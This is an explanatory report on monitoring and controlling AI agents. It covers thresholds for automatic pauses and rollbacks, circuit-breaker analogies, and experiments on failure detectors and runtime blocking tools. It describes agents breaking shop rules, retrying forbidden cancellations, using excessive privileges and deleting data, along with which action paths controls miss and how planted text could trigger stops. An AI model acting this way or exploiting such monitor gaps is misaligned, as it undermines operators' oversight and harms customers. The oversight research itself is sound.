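Suppose the shop's agent is moving customer addresses from an old table to a new one, and the platform stops it halfway. Half the addresses are now in each table, and the checkout fails for many customers. This happens whether or not the flagged action was appropriate. If D is the cost of this damage, the threshold becomes

p > (C + D) / (C + L)

If C is $200 and L is $50,000, a D of $10,000 raises the threshold from 0.4% to about 20%. If D is as large as L, an automatic stop always costs more than it saves. The platform can reduce D by stopping the agent only at safe points, such as between database transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail.

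An intervention can also derail an agent that was doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model, called a critic, to predict when an agent would fail its task. The critic did this well. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it gave the step from the failed run a higher risk score about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

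On a set of questions that require several pieces of information, these interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 35–39%. Another model lost at most four percentage points. Most of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After a single rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which led to more interventions.

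Vasudev and colleagues derive a condition of the same form as the one above. Let p now be the share of all runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate rises only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one model failed 89% of its runs. The intervention rescued 12% of the failing runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones, so it would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. In the full test, intervention helped slightly, as the formula predicts, and the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

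Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before enabling it. They studied unsuccessful runs, which are far more common than inappropriate actions. If ten in a million actions were inappropriate, a pilot of this size would probably contain none. It could still show how often the platform's interventions ruin good runs, but not how much harm they prevent.

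### Repeated and deliberate interruptions

The formula gives every interruption the same weight, but the first pause of the day might delay the agent by a minute, while the tenth might make it miss a deadline or lead staff to turn the monitor off. A platform can limit interruptions per run (Vasudev and colleagues allowed three), but it then needs a rule for what happens when the limit is reached. For severe alerts, referring the run to a person is safer than letting it continue.

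Someone may also cause stops on purpose. If certain text in a product review makes the platform stop any agent that reads it, 500 such reviews could cost the shop $100,000 at $200 per stop, while costing the person who posted them almost nothing. The false alerts would also lower p, so the shop might be tempted to ignore alerts that matter. The shop can limit the damage by pausing only the run that read the review and quarantining the review, so that other agents keep working.

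### Why a pause needs less evidence

C depends on the response, so each response has its own threshold. Suppose a flagged action would cause a loss of $1,000 by the time an operator could respond, and each of three responses would prevent it:

| Response | Cost if the action was legitimate | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent for a few minutes | $10 | 1% |
| Terminate the run | $200 | 17% |
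| Restore the database from the last snapshot | $5,000, because newer orders are lost | 83% |

If p is 5%, the platform should pause the agent but not terminate the run or restore the database.

Pausing the agent also weakens the case for more drastic automatic action. A paused agent causes no further loss, so terminating it now instead of in ten minutes prevents almost nothing. L for termination is therefore close to zero, and the threshold is close to 100%. The operator has time to find out what happened.

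Pausing an agent is not enough if the harm continues during the pause. A program that the agent started may keep running, or a queue may keep sending emails that the agent wrote. The platform may then have to end those processes or revoke the agent's credentials before a person has looked. A pause also becomes more disruptive the longer it lasts, so someone has to decide in advance what happens if no operator responds.

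Automatic repair needs more evidence than a pause because it requires a correct diagnosis as well as a correct alert. The platform may correctly flag a deletion as inappropriate but restore the wrong version of the data. Partnership on AI considers whether an agent's actions are reversible, and the same test is just as useful for judging the platform's response. An operator can resume a paused run in seconds, but restoring a snapshot may permanently overwrite orders.

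### Automating information, decisions and actions

Asking whether oversight should be automatic or human is too coarse, since a platform can automate some parts of it and not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguish four functions, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic:

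- **Information acquisition:** the platform collects the agent's calls and their results.
- **Information analysis:** a monitor estimates the probability that an action is inappropriate.
- **Decision:** someone or something chooses between a pause, a block and other responses.
- **Action:** the platform carries out the chosen response.

A sensible design for the shop might fully automate the first two functions, since no person can read every call. It could automate the decision to pause but leave the decision to restore data to an engineer. Software could then carry out any restoration the engineer approves, because typing the commands by hand would be slow and might introduce new errors.

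At intermediate levels of automation, the platform could recommend a response and wait for approval, or announce a response and carry it out unless the operator objects within a minute. If the operator is asleep, only the second option results in action, so the choice should depend on whether inaction or a mistaken response would do more harm.

Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a design mainly by how it affects people's performance: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Their secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. An automatic pause may therefore save the shop's data but give operators less practice at recognising when an agent is going wrong.

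### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic stops. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when prices fall too far in a day. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The present version compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its closing value on the previous day:

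| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% (Level 3) | Halt for the rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, which prevents a market hovering around 7% from stopping again and again.

The exchanges set these thresholds after several attempts, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of exchanges and trading firms. In early 1997 the first threshold was a 350-point fall in the Dow, then about 5.4%. The index rose, and by October 350 points was only 4.5%. The breaker halted trading that month on a day when regulators later saw little evidence that the market was running out of buyers. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%. In the "flash crash"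 of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without reaching that threshold, and the exchanges later lowered it to 7%.

An agent platform could repeat the mistake of 1997 by setting a fixed limit of, say, 50 deletions an hour. As the shop grows, ordinary work will cross this limit more often.

The breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, partly because prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. The decision to halt was automatic, but not every exchange carried it out automatically. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade futures contracts on the index, halted trading by hand after hearing about the breach on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which investors traded about 4,400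 contracts.

Critics argue that a circuit breaker can make a market fall worse. If investors fear that they will soon be unable to sell, they may rush to sell first, which pushes prices towards the threshold that halts trading. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found the effect in a mathematical model of a market. They also found matching patterns in trading data, where prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached the threshold.

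China's experience supports the critics. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China introduced a breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

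The US evidence is mixed. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' own federation, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, because the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. That reasoning is weak, since the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. It is also hard to know how the market would have behaved without the breaker, as the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out.

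Much shorter pauses can also help. During the flash crash, CME's software automatically paused trading in one futures contract for five seconds. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC, the software is designed to do this when it detects that a chain of automatic orders could move the price too far. The pause lets new orders arrive, and CME Group (2010) credits it with the recovery that followed. CME has an interest in this account, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that regulators also found that selling pressure eased and prices stabilised after the pause. The market recovered without anyone having to terminate the program behind the original wave of sales, which kept selling for about another five minutes.

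A five-second pause would rarely be enough for an agent. The market recovered because other traders used the time to place orders, but a paused agent will resume the same course unless a person or another program intervenes. Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the magnet effect study, told Vereckey that regulators should consider direct signs that a market has stopped working, not only how far prices have fallen. That advice about thresholds applies to agents more directly than the pause does. For the shop, evidence that customers are still writing to a table is a better reason to stop a deletion than the number of tables already deleted.

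### Speed and judgement

The main argument for automatic responses is that people can't keep up. Partnership on AI considers human oversight increasingly hard to scale because agents act quickly and in complicated ways. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. If an operator doesn't have time to understand an alert before approving or rejecting it, waiting for their decision delays the response and adds little judgement. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that having humans in the loop is not enough for agents.

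One argument for having a person decide is that the right response often depends on context the monitor doesn't have. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags a possible violation, someone has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, which takes expertise in banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. Another argument is accountability, since a rejected client may reasonably expect a person to be able to change the decision and to give a fuller explanation than that a score exceeded a threshold.

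These arguments are often compatible, because a platform can pause an agent without judging whether its action was right. The bank could automatically hold the client's application and have a specialist decide on it the same day. Cases are harder when pausing the agent is itself dangerous and nobody can respond in time, such as when an agent is redirecting emergency calls during an outage. For these cases, someone must decide in advance whether the agent should continue, hand over to a simpler backup system or stop.

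Even a fully automatic response depends on human judgements about p, L and C. A company can keep some accountability by naming the person who sets these values, recording that person's reasons, and having them revise the values when reviews of past alerts show the values were wrong.

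## Experiments on detecting errors in agent runs

Whether a platform should stop an agent automatically depends on how often its monitor is right. Researchers usually measure this by applying several detectors to runs with known outcomes and counting the alarms. The detectors in these experiments learn from example runs or rely on a language model's general knowledge, so nobody has to write a rule for each mistake. However, nearly all the experiments measure whether the agent failed at its task, not whether it did something inappropriate.

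### How a detector computes its score

The simplest detector is a general-purpose language model that reads the task and the trajectory so far. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one as a baseline in *PrefixGuard*. They gave it the beginning of a run and asked for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the run would fail within three more steps.

The score can also come from the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. In one of their baselines, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, asked a small model whether the latest step contained a critical error and calculated

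probability that the step is sound = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the result is 0.75. The detector raises an alarm at the first step where the result falls below a threshold.

Another approach is to train a smaller model on labelled runs. AgentForesight's detector is a language model with 7 billion parameters that checks teams of agents. Part of its training uses pairs of prompts that differ by a single step. The first prompt stops just before the error, and the correct answer is to continue. The second adds the step containing the error, and the correct answer is an alarm that names that step and the agent responsible.

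PrefixGuard's detector is far smaller and uses no language model during the run. It converts the record of each step into weighted word counts, sorts the step into learned event types, and updates hₜ, a numerical summary of the run so far. The risk score is

rₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where w and b are learned and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training labels come only from the outcome of the run. With a horizon of three steps, a step's label is 1 if the run ends in failure within three more steps, and 0 otherwise. In a failed run of 20 steps, steps 17 to 20 have the label 1 and the first 16 have the label 0, even if the agent made its mistake at step 5.

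An anomaly detector needs no failed runs at all. Dubey's CUSUM monitor, which learns from healthy runs, scores each feature of a step by its prediction error:

((actual value − predicted value) / usual prediction error)²

If the monitor predicts an output of 200 words and is usually off by 50, and the agent writes 500, the score is 36. The monitor takes the highest score among the features for each of several predictors, then adds the average of these scores to the running total.

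Dubey describes Trajectory Guard, by Laksh Advani (2026), as another detector that learns from normal behaviour alone. It uses a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence and then tries to reconstruct it. A network trained only on normal sequences tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. Trajectory Guard scores a completed plan, while Dubey's monitor scores each step as it arrives.

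A probe is a small formula, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict an outcome from activations, the long lists of numbers that the agent's language model produces as it processes text. Only a platform with access to the model's internals can use one. *Doomed from the Start* (Dubey, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that probes can predict eventual failure from the first round, much earlier than observable behaviour allows. A prediction that early may reflect the task's difficulty more than any mistake, since the agent has barely begun. It could help a platform avoid wasting money on a run that is likely to fail, but it wouldn't show which action to block.

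### Judging whether a run is faulty

In the shop's case, a detector could correctly judge that the run is faulty, identify the deletion of `checkout_test` as the faulty step, or raise the alarm while the snapshots still exist. It may do one of these well and the others badly.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first two in *TrajAD*. They started with more than 30,000 correct runs from 13 kinds of task, including coding, web navigation and simulated household chores, and made a faulty copy of nearly every one. Each copy has one altered step, such as a wrong tool call, a pointless loop or a failure to stop once the task was complete. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as though the error had happened.

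Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these runs, which raised its F1 score from 70.4% to 81.8%. F1 combines precision and recall (the share of faulty runs detected). A model twice the size did no better, with or without training. The paper doesn't report a separate false alarm rate. Half the test runs were faulty, so the model's precision would be much lower on a platform where errors are rare.

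Zhang and colleagues report false alarms separately. Their dataset, AFTraj-2K, contains 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs on maths, coding and research tasks. In the test, each detector read every run one step at a time. AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs (77%) and 4 of 169 successful ones (2.4%). General-purpose models raised far more false alarms, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagging 43% of successful runs and GPT-4.1 flagging 86%.

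These rates are partly due to repeated checking. Runs average 11.5 steps, so independent false alarms on 5% of steps would flag about 45% of healthy runs.

In another experiment, Dubey tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on 161 prompts. It detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases where the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent received corrupted information. The anomaly monitor caught all the corruption cases in the same collection of runs.

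This matters for platforms that use a second monitor to reduce false alerts. If the shop required the judge to confirm the anomaly monitor's alerts, it would discard most of the correct alerts about corrupted information. Raising an alert when either one finds a problem would keep those correct alerts but produce more false ones.

Across nine collections of runs with real tools, the anomaly monitor detected between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of those that had retrieved the wrong document. An agent that reads the wrong document may still behave as usual. Adding features that compare tool results with the agent's queries raised detection of such content errors from 27% to 58%.

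### Locating the faulty step

Locating an error is harder than noticing that a run contains one. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it had the right step number and a description of the error similar to the true one. Their trained model was correct in 54% of cases, and no untrained model exceeded 10%. They required the description because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. Guessing may have worked partly because the researchers preferred to put errors in the middle of a run.

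Zhang and colleagues label the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction could have turned failure into success. AgentForesight correctly identified this step in 97 of the 163 failed runs (60%). Of its 28 wrong locations, 21 were off by one step. An engineer reading the trace afterwards would probably still find the error, but a platform that blocked the step after a deletion would be too late to prevent the deletion.

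In one example from Zhang and colleagues, three detectors reached different results on the same run. A manager agent asked a search agent for the name of a town. At step 3, the search agent returned Horwich instead of Bolton, the correct answer, and the manager accepted it. Gemini 3 Flash flagged the manager's plan at step 2, before anything had gone wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed the whole run and flagged no error. AgentForesight attributed the error to the search agent, but at step 5. Zhang and colleagues present this as the successful result, although they place the error at step 3.

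PrefixGuard's first alert shows when the risk became high, which may be long after the mistake that caused it. It isn't designed to locate that mistake.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is useful for intervention only if it comes in time to prevent something. Huang and colleagues measured how early alerts came, using about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks and holding out a tenth of the runs for testing. They set each threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. The lead in the table is the share of the run remaining at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs, with those the monitor missed counted as zero.

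| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged before the last step | Average lead | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | nearly 100% | 17% | 12% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 56% | 10% |
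| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 10% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 62% | 11% |

A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but changes what the monitor predicts. With an unlimited horizon, the monitor predicts whether the run will ever fail, and it may do so before the agent has made any mistake.

A simple statistical method that looks for unusual combinations of tool calls flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, with fewer than 10% false alarms. The detection rate alone would be misleading, because the method's average lead was only 4–8%, so many of its alerts came just before the run ended.

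One failed run from τ²-Bench shows what PrefixGuard receives and produces. An agent is helping a simulated customer whose picture messages don't work. It diagnoses the phone and tops up the customer's data, exactly as in a successful run on the same task. In the successful run, the agent then checks the network settings, switches the phone from 2G to 4G/5G and restores picture messaging. In the failed run, the agent calls a tool that isn't available and repeats various repairs, but leaves the phone on 2G.

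After each step, the monitor receives a record of the action, the tool and its arguments, the result and the status. Huang and colleagues also condensed the monitor into a small map of states, each with its own risk, so that people can follow its path:

| Step | What happens in the run | What the monitor shows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening steps | Diagnosis and data top-up | The same path as the successful run |
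| 13 | The problem remains unsolved | First alert, with a 96.5% risk of failure within three steps |
| 14–18 | The agent tries more repairs | The path passes through other states |
| 19 | Picture messages still don't work | A return to the alert state |
| 20 | The agent hands the customer over, unresolved | The benchmark records a failure |

The alert came seven steps before the end of the run, which might have given an operator enough time to point out the network setting. But it counted as a wrong prediction under the definition used in training, because the run didn't fail within three steps. The same alert can therefore lower a score for predicting each step and raise a score for warning in time.

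The monitor also never identified the 2G setting as the problem. The researchers found that by comparing the two paths with the recorded actions.

AgentForesight's published scores don't measure how early it raises an alarm. They compare the step it identifies as the error with the true one, so an alarm at step 9 can still count as correct if it identifies an error at step 4. Most failures in the dataset also leave little time to respond. When Dubey tested the anomaly monitor on 771 failed runs from AFTraj-2K, 61% of them ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor detected none of these. It detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining, which made up only 7% of the total.

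A narrow check can detect errors much sooner. Dubey wrote one that tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught fewer than half of the cases of corrupted information, but it raised an alarm within one step of the error in 215 of the 218 runs it flagged.

### What the detectors cost to run

A detector that checks every step must be cheap and quick. Zhang and colleagues measured 25.8 seconds per check for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about $3 per thousand checks. At that price, checking a million actions a day would cost about $3,000 daily. If the agent had to wait for each check, a ten-step run would take over four minutes longer.

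AgentForesight takes about one second per check on an Nvidia H200, a high-end data centre chip. A million checks a day would require 12 of these chips if each handled one check at a time.

Dubey's anomaly monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, including feature collection, so one computer could process the same million actions in about 15 minutes. PrefixGuard also avoids calling a language model, and its computation per step stays the same however long the run becomes, whereas a language model that rereads the trajectory at every step has more to read each time.

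A platform could run a lightweight detector on every step and send only suspicious runs to a language model judge. In a simulation by Dubey, this arrangement caught 82% as many failures as a judge that checked every step, with 8% as many calls. The simulation assumed that the judge detects 90% of failures. With the accuracy Dubey later measured for Gemini, the 82% fell to 43%.

### A failed task is not an inappropriate action

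AFTraj-2K labels a run "safe" if it succeeds and has no step whose correction would have changed the outcome. The shop's agent removed the leftover tables, so deleting `checkout_test` and the snapshots too would not necessarily make its run unsafe under this definition. A detector trained on these labels could learn to ignore deletions like these, which are the actions that matter most here.

Conversely, many failures are harmless. An agent that answers "Horwich" instead of "Bolton" has not exceeded its authority. TrajAD counts a needless loop as an anomaly, but the loop may do no damage beyond wasting money.

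Huang and colleagues measured how far the two differ, which is rarely done. They wrote five rules for a simulated shop, such as "only cancel a pending order" and "refund only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card", and checked 359 runs against them.

| | Broke at least one rule | No violation found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 21 | 244 | 265 |
| Task failed | 19 | 75 | 94 |

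A perfect detector of task failure would have flagged 94 runs, of which only 19 (20%) broke a rule. It would have missed 21 of the 40 runs that broke a rule. Failure is still some evidence of a violation, since only 8% of successful runs broke a rule.

These numbers depend on the choice of rules, which the researchers wrote after inspecting failures. Many of the violations were also only attempts. The shop's software rejected the forbidden call at least once in 16 of the 21 successful runs. Rejected attempts matter less for immediate harm, but an operator might still want to know that an agent keeps trying to cancel orders it shouldn't.

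Dubey tested the anomaly monitor on 604 runs from ATBench, a dataset that labels each run as safe or unsafe. The monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs overall. It detected 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. These results are closer to what a platform needs to know than any figure for task failure. However, the labels apply to whole runs, so the test can't show whether the alarms came before or after the unsafe action.

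### Injected and natural errors

Researchers inject errors so that they know exactly where each one is, but these errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. In TrajAD, everything after the altered step comes from a language model that was told to continue the error. A detector might learn to recognize the switch to that model's text, which would not help it detect errors on a real platform.

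AFTraj-2K contains both kinds. For natural failures, several calls to a language model proposed the decisive step and others checked the proposals. The share of injected errors varies greatly between types of task, and so does AgentForesight's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scores here combine recall and precision for naming the exact step:

| Type of task | Failed runs with injected errors | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
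|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100% | 78.9% | 49.3% |
| Maths | 84% | 77.4% | 50.3% |
| Research and other tool use | 31% | 48.7% | 41.8% |

AgentForesight leads by 27 to 30 percentage points on the types of task where most errors are injected, but by only 7 where most are natural. This may be because it learned what injected errors look like. The comparison can't confirm this, because the types of task also differ in other ways and the labels for natural errors are less certain. Separate scores for injected and natural errors within each type of task would be more informative.

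Dubey collected 30 runs without injecting errors and found 11 failures. In seven of them the agent stopped without giving an answer, and in three it made up a figure. The anomaly monitor caught one of the three invented figures and ranked the failures overall no better than chance. Even after recalibration for these runs, it flagged 36% of the healthy ones. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven silent stops without a false alarm. Eleven failures are too few for reliable percentages, but they give reason to doubt that results on injected errors will apply to errors that occur naturally.

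### Tests on unfamiliar tasks and agents

A detector also has to work on tasks and agents it hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues trained a version of their model without household tasks and then tested it on them. It judged runs almost as well as a model that had seen such tasks, with an F1 score of 83.1% compared with 83.8%, but it was worse at locating the error, at 38% compared with 53%. The same procedure produced the injected errors in both cases, so the test doesn't show whether the model can detect new kinds of error.

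Zhang and colleagues tested AgentForesight on Who&When, a collection of failed runs from other teams' agents. They report that it identified the correct step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't be based on the same number of runs, since the collection covers only 127 agent systems. They would fit, for example, 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1. If each detector's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm, AgentForesight may have located no more errors than GPT-4.1. The collection also contains no successful runs, so the test can't show whether AgentForesight's low false alarm rate holds for other teams' agents.

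Huang and colleagues say they haven't tested PrefixGuard on unseen tasks or agents. Every task in their test also appears in the training data, so the monitor could partly be recognising tasks that agents often fail. This is more plausible because a model that averaged the words of all steps so far, ignoring their order, matched or outperformed PrefixGuard in 15 of their 24 settings. Word averages can reveal which task an agent is working on, although they can also reveal repeated errors.

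The Qwen and Llama test showed that Dubey's anomaly monitor needs new healthy runs and a new threshold for each agent. Some fixed checks worked for both models without adjustment. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from its tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Dubey developed these checks on Qwen runs. On 120 new Qwen runs, they caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 correct runs. On the same tasks with Llama, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten correct runs. The checks work only for tasks where someone can say in advance which calls are necessary and how to calculate the answer. The shop could use a similar check to compare the tables an agent deletes with a list the engineer has approved.

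## Experiments on automatic blocking, correction and rollback

When a detector raises an alarm, the platform can respond without waiting for a person. It can refuse a tool call before the call takes effect, insert a correction that the agent reads before its next step, or restore an earlier state of the agent and its data. The rule for responding automatically weighs the harm a response prevents against the work it disrupts, so applying it requires figures for both. Experiments provide some of these figures, mostly from simulated homes, shops and banks, where a wrong response does no real harm.

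### Refusing a tool call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The agent can therefore send the money at once if Bob is the user's son, but must check with the user first if he is a new colleague. A rule can also end the run, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider.

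Researchers tested the rules on a household robot agent, giving it both safe instructions and hazardous ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions with the rules in place, compared with 0% to 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, but a rule that asks the user must also wait for a reply.

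In another test, the researchers acted as the user and gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky request. The agent tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers approved 58 of those as harmless, so 17% of the flags were unnecessary even though every request was meant to be risky. That share would probably be much higher in ordinary work, where most programs are harmless.

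Wang and colleagues also had a language model write rules. Given a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering plants. For a simulated car, it wrote a rule to stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which can itself cause an accident in traffic. The researchers' own rule instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

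AgentTrust, a program described by Yang (2026), gives each proposed action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. "Review" holds the action for a person or a second check. The program also suggests safer alternatives. For example, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer modify a file, the program suggests letting only the owner do so. An optional language model examines ambiguous cases, and the program adopts the more severe of the model's and the rules' verdicts. If the model is unavailable, the verdict is "review". This is safe, but an outage could flood the operator with requests.

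AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios, typically within a few milliseconds. It reached 96.7% on another 630, but Yang had already patched the rules using those scenarios, so the higher figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on new cases. Accuracy also gives equal weight to blocking a harmless call and allowing a dangerous one, although one error may do a thousand times more harm than the other. The scenarios test each verdict separately, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent could still finish with AgentTrust running.

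### Which actions a control can check

A control can block an action only if the action passes through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and counted how many a control can check from each position. The counts exclude paths that a control can check in some set-ups but not others.

| Position of the control | Paths checked by design | What it can inspect |
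|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tool servers | 1 of 15, or 3 if all tool servers are behind the gateway | The full content of requests that pass through |
| Inside the agent software | 5 of 15 | The tool's name, its arguments and the session |
| Operating system | 13 of 15 | File paths and network addresses, but not which tool or session they belong to |

Operating system controls therefore have the widest coverage but the least information about what an action means. They could detect that a program opened a database file, but not that an engineer had asked the agent to delete only leftover tables. They also pick up activity from unrelated programs, which could add false alarms.

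Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 fixed actions on real deployments and compared each control's log with an independent record from the operating system. Controls inside the agent software checked seven of the 15. The operating system control, a product called ActPlane, also checked seven. Its position would have allowed it to check far more, but it didn't monitor every type of event. The two sets didn't overlap, so together the controls would have covered 14 of the 15.

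These actions represented only four of the 15 paths, and the figures for the other paths come from analyzing the designs. "Checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, not that it made the right decision.

### Inserting a correction

A correction lets the agent continue, so it can preserve work that a block would end. AgentTether, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, developed, adds corrections when an agent retries a task it has failed. It works as follows:

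1. **Diagnosis.** After the failed run, the software maps which steps depended on earlier ones and picks out unusual steps. A language model names the likely cause, and the software puts guidance at the start of the next attempt.
2. **Loop detection.** During that attempt, the software flags any repeated call to the same tool with identical arguments.
3. **Drift score.** The software converts the agent's intent (the task plus the guidance) and its latest action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scores how dissimilar they are. The threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else.
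4. **Confirmation.** If a high-risk action exceeds its threshold, a second language model checks whether the agent has really drifted.
5. **Restraint.** The software spaces its corrections out, avoids repeating reminders and chooses the least disruptive option. Once the agent has done everything the guidance required, it stops intervening.
6. **Insertion.** The software appends the correction to the tool's result. If the agent was about to reply in text, it inserts a message in the user's name instead.

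After tool calls, the software smooths the drift score so that one exploratory step doesn't set off a correction. The usual formula, with the weight of 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues chose, is

smoothed score = 0.3 × new score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score

If the previous smoothed score was 0.30 and the new score is 0.60, the result is 0.39. That is high enough to flag a deletion but not a search.

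The software also checks during the run whether the agent has taken the steps in the guidance, and reminds it if not. Zhao and colleagues added these checks because agents gradually stop following guidance they receive only at the start. In 173 retries, 99% of agents followed the guidance at first, 71% still did after five tool calls, and fewer than half did after 13.

They tested AgentTether on 261 simulated customer service tasks for a shop, an airline and a bank. The agent, based on the model Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of them at first. Each method then had up to three more attempts:

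| Method | Failed tasks repaired | Bank tasks repaired | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 of 123 (43%) | 22 of 83 | 16.3 minutes |
| Retry with the benchmark's assessment | 48 (39%) | 17 | 13.2 minutes |
| Retry after the agent's own critique | 55 (45%) | 22 | 14.7 minutes |
| AgentTether, guidance at the start only | 74 (60%) | 39 | 13.5 minutes |
| AgentTether, guidance and corrections | 85 (69%) | 49 | 15.6 minutes |

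Corrections during the run fixed 16 tasks that guidance alone did not, but failed on five that guidance alone had fixed. The difference was statistically significant only on the bank tasks, where corrections fixed 13 and failed on three. The software intervened about 29 times per task in those three failures, compared with 11 in the 13 successes. In the failures, it repeatedly warned about an action that the task required, and the agent kept revising its plan instead of carrying it out.

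All 123 tasks had already failed, so the experiment can't measure how often corrections would disrupt a run that was going well. The benchmark also identified the failed runs for the software, and a live platform often won't have that information.

Corrections after a tool call also come too late to prevent that call's effects, so they can't replace a block.

### Checkpoints and compensating actions

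When prevention fails, the platform may be able to restore a checkpoint, a stored copy of an earlier state. For effects outside its own systems, it needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the original one, such as refunding a payment. Database researchers proposed using compensating actions for long transactions in 1987, according to *POLAR* (2026). If one step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

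Suppose an agent at the shop orders goods from a supplier, charges a customer $80, and emails the customer a confirmation before anyone notices the order was a mistake. Restoring the shop's database would remove the order from its records, but the supplier would still ship the goods and the customer would still have been charged $80. The platform has to refund the customer and cancel with the supplier. It can't unsend the email and can only send another to correct what the customer believes.

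Disclosure is even harder to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats it separately because restoring a local file doesn't prove that recipients no longer have the information. If the email contained another customer's address, neither a checkpoint nor a compensating action would make the address private again.

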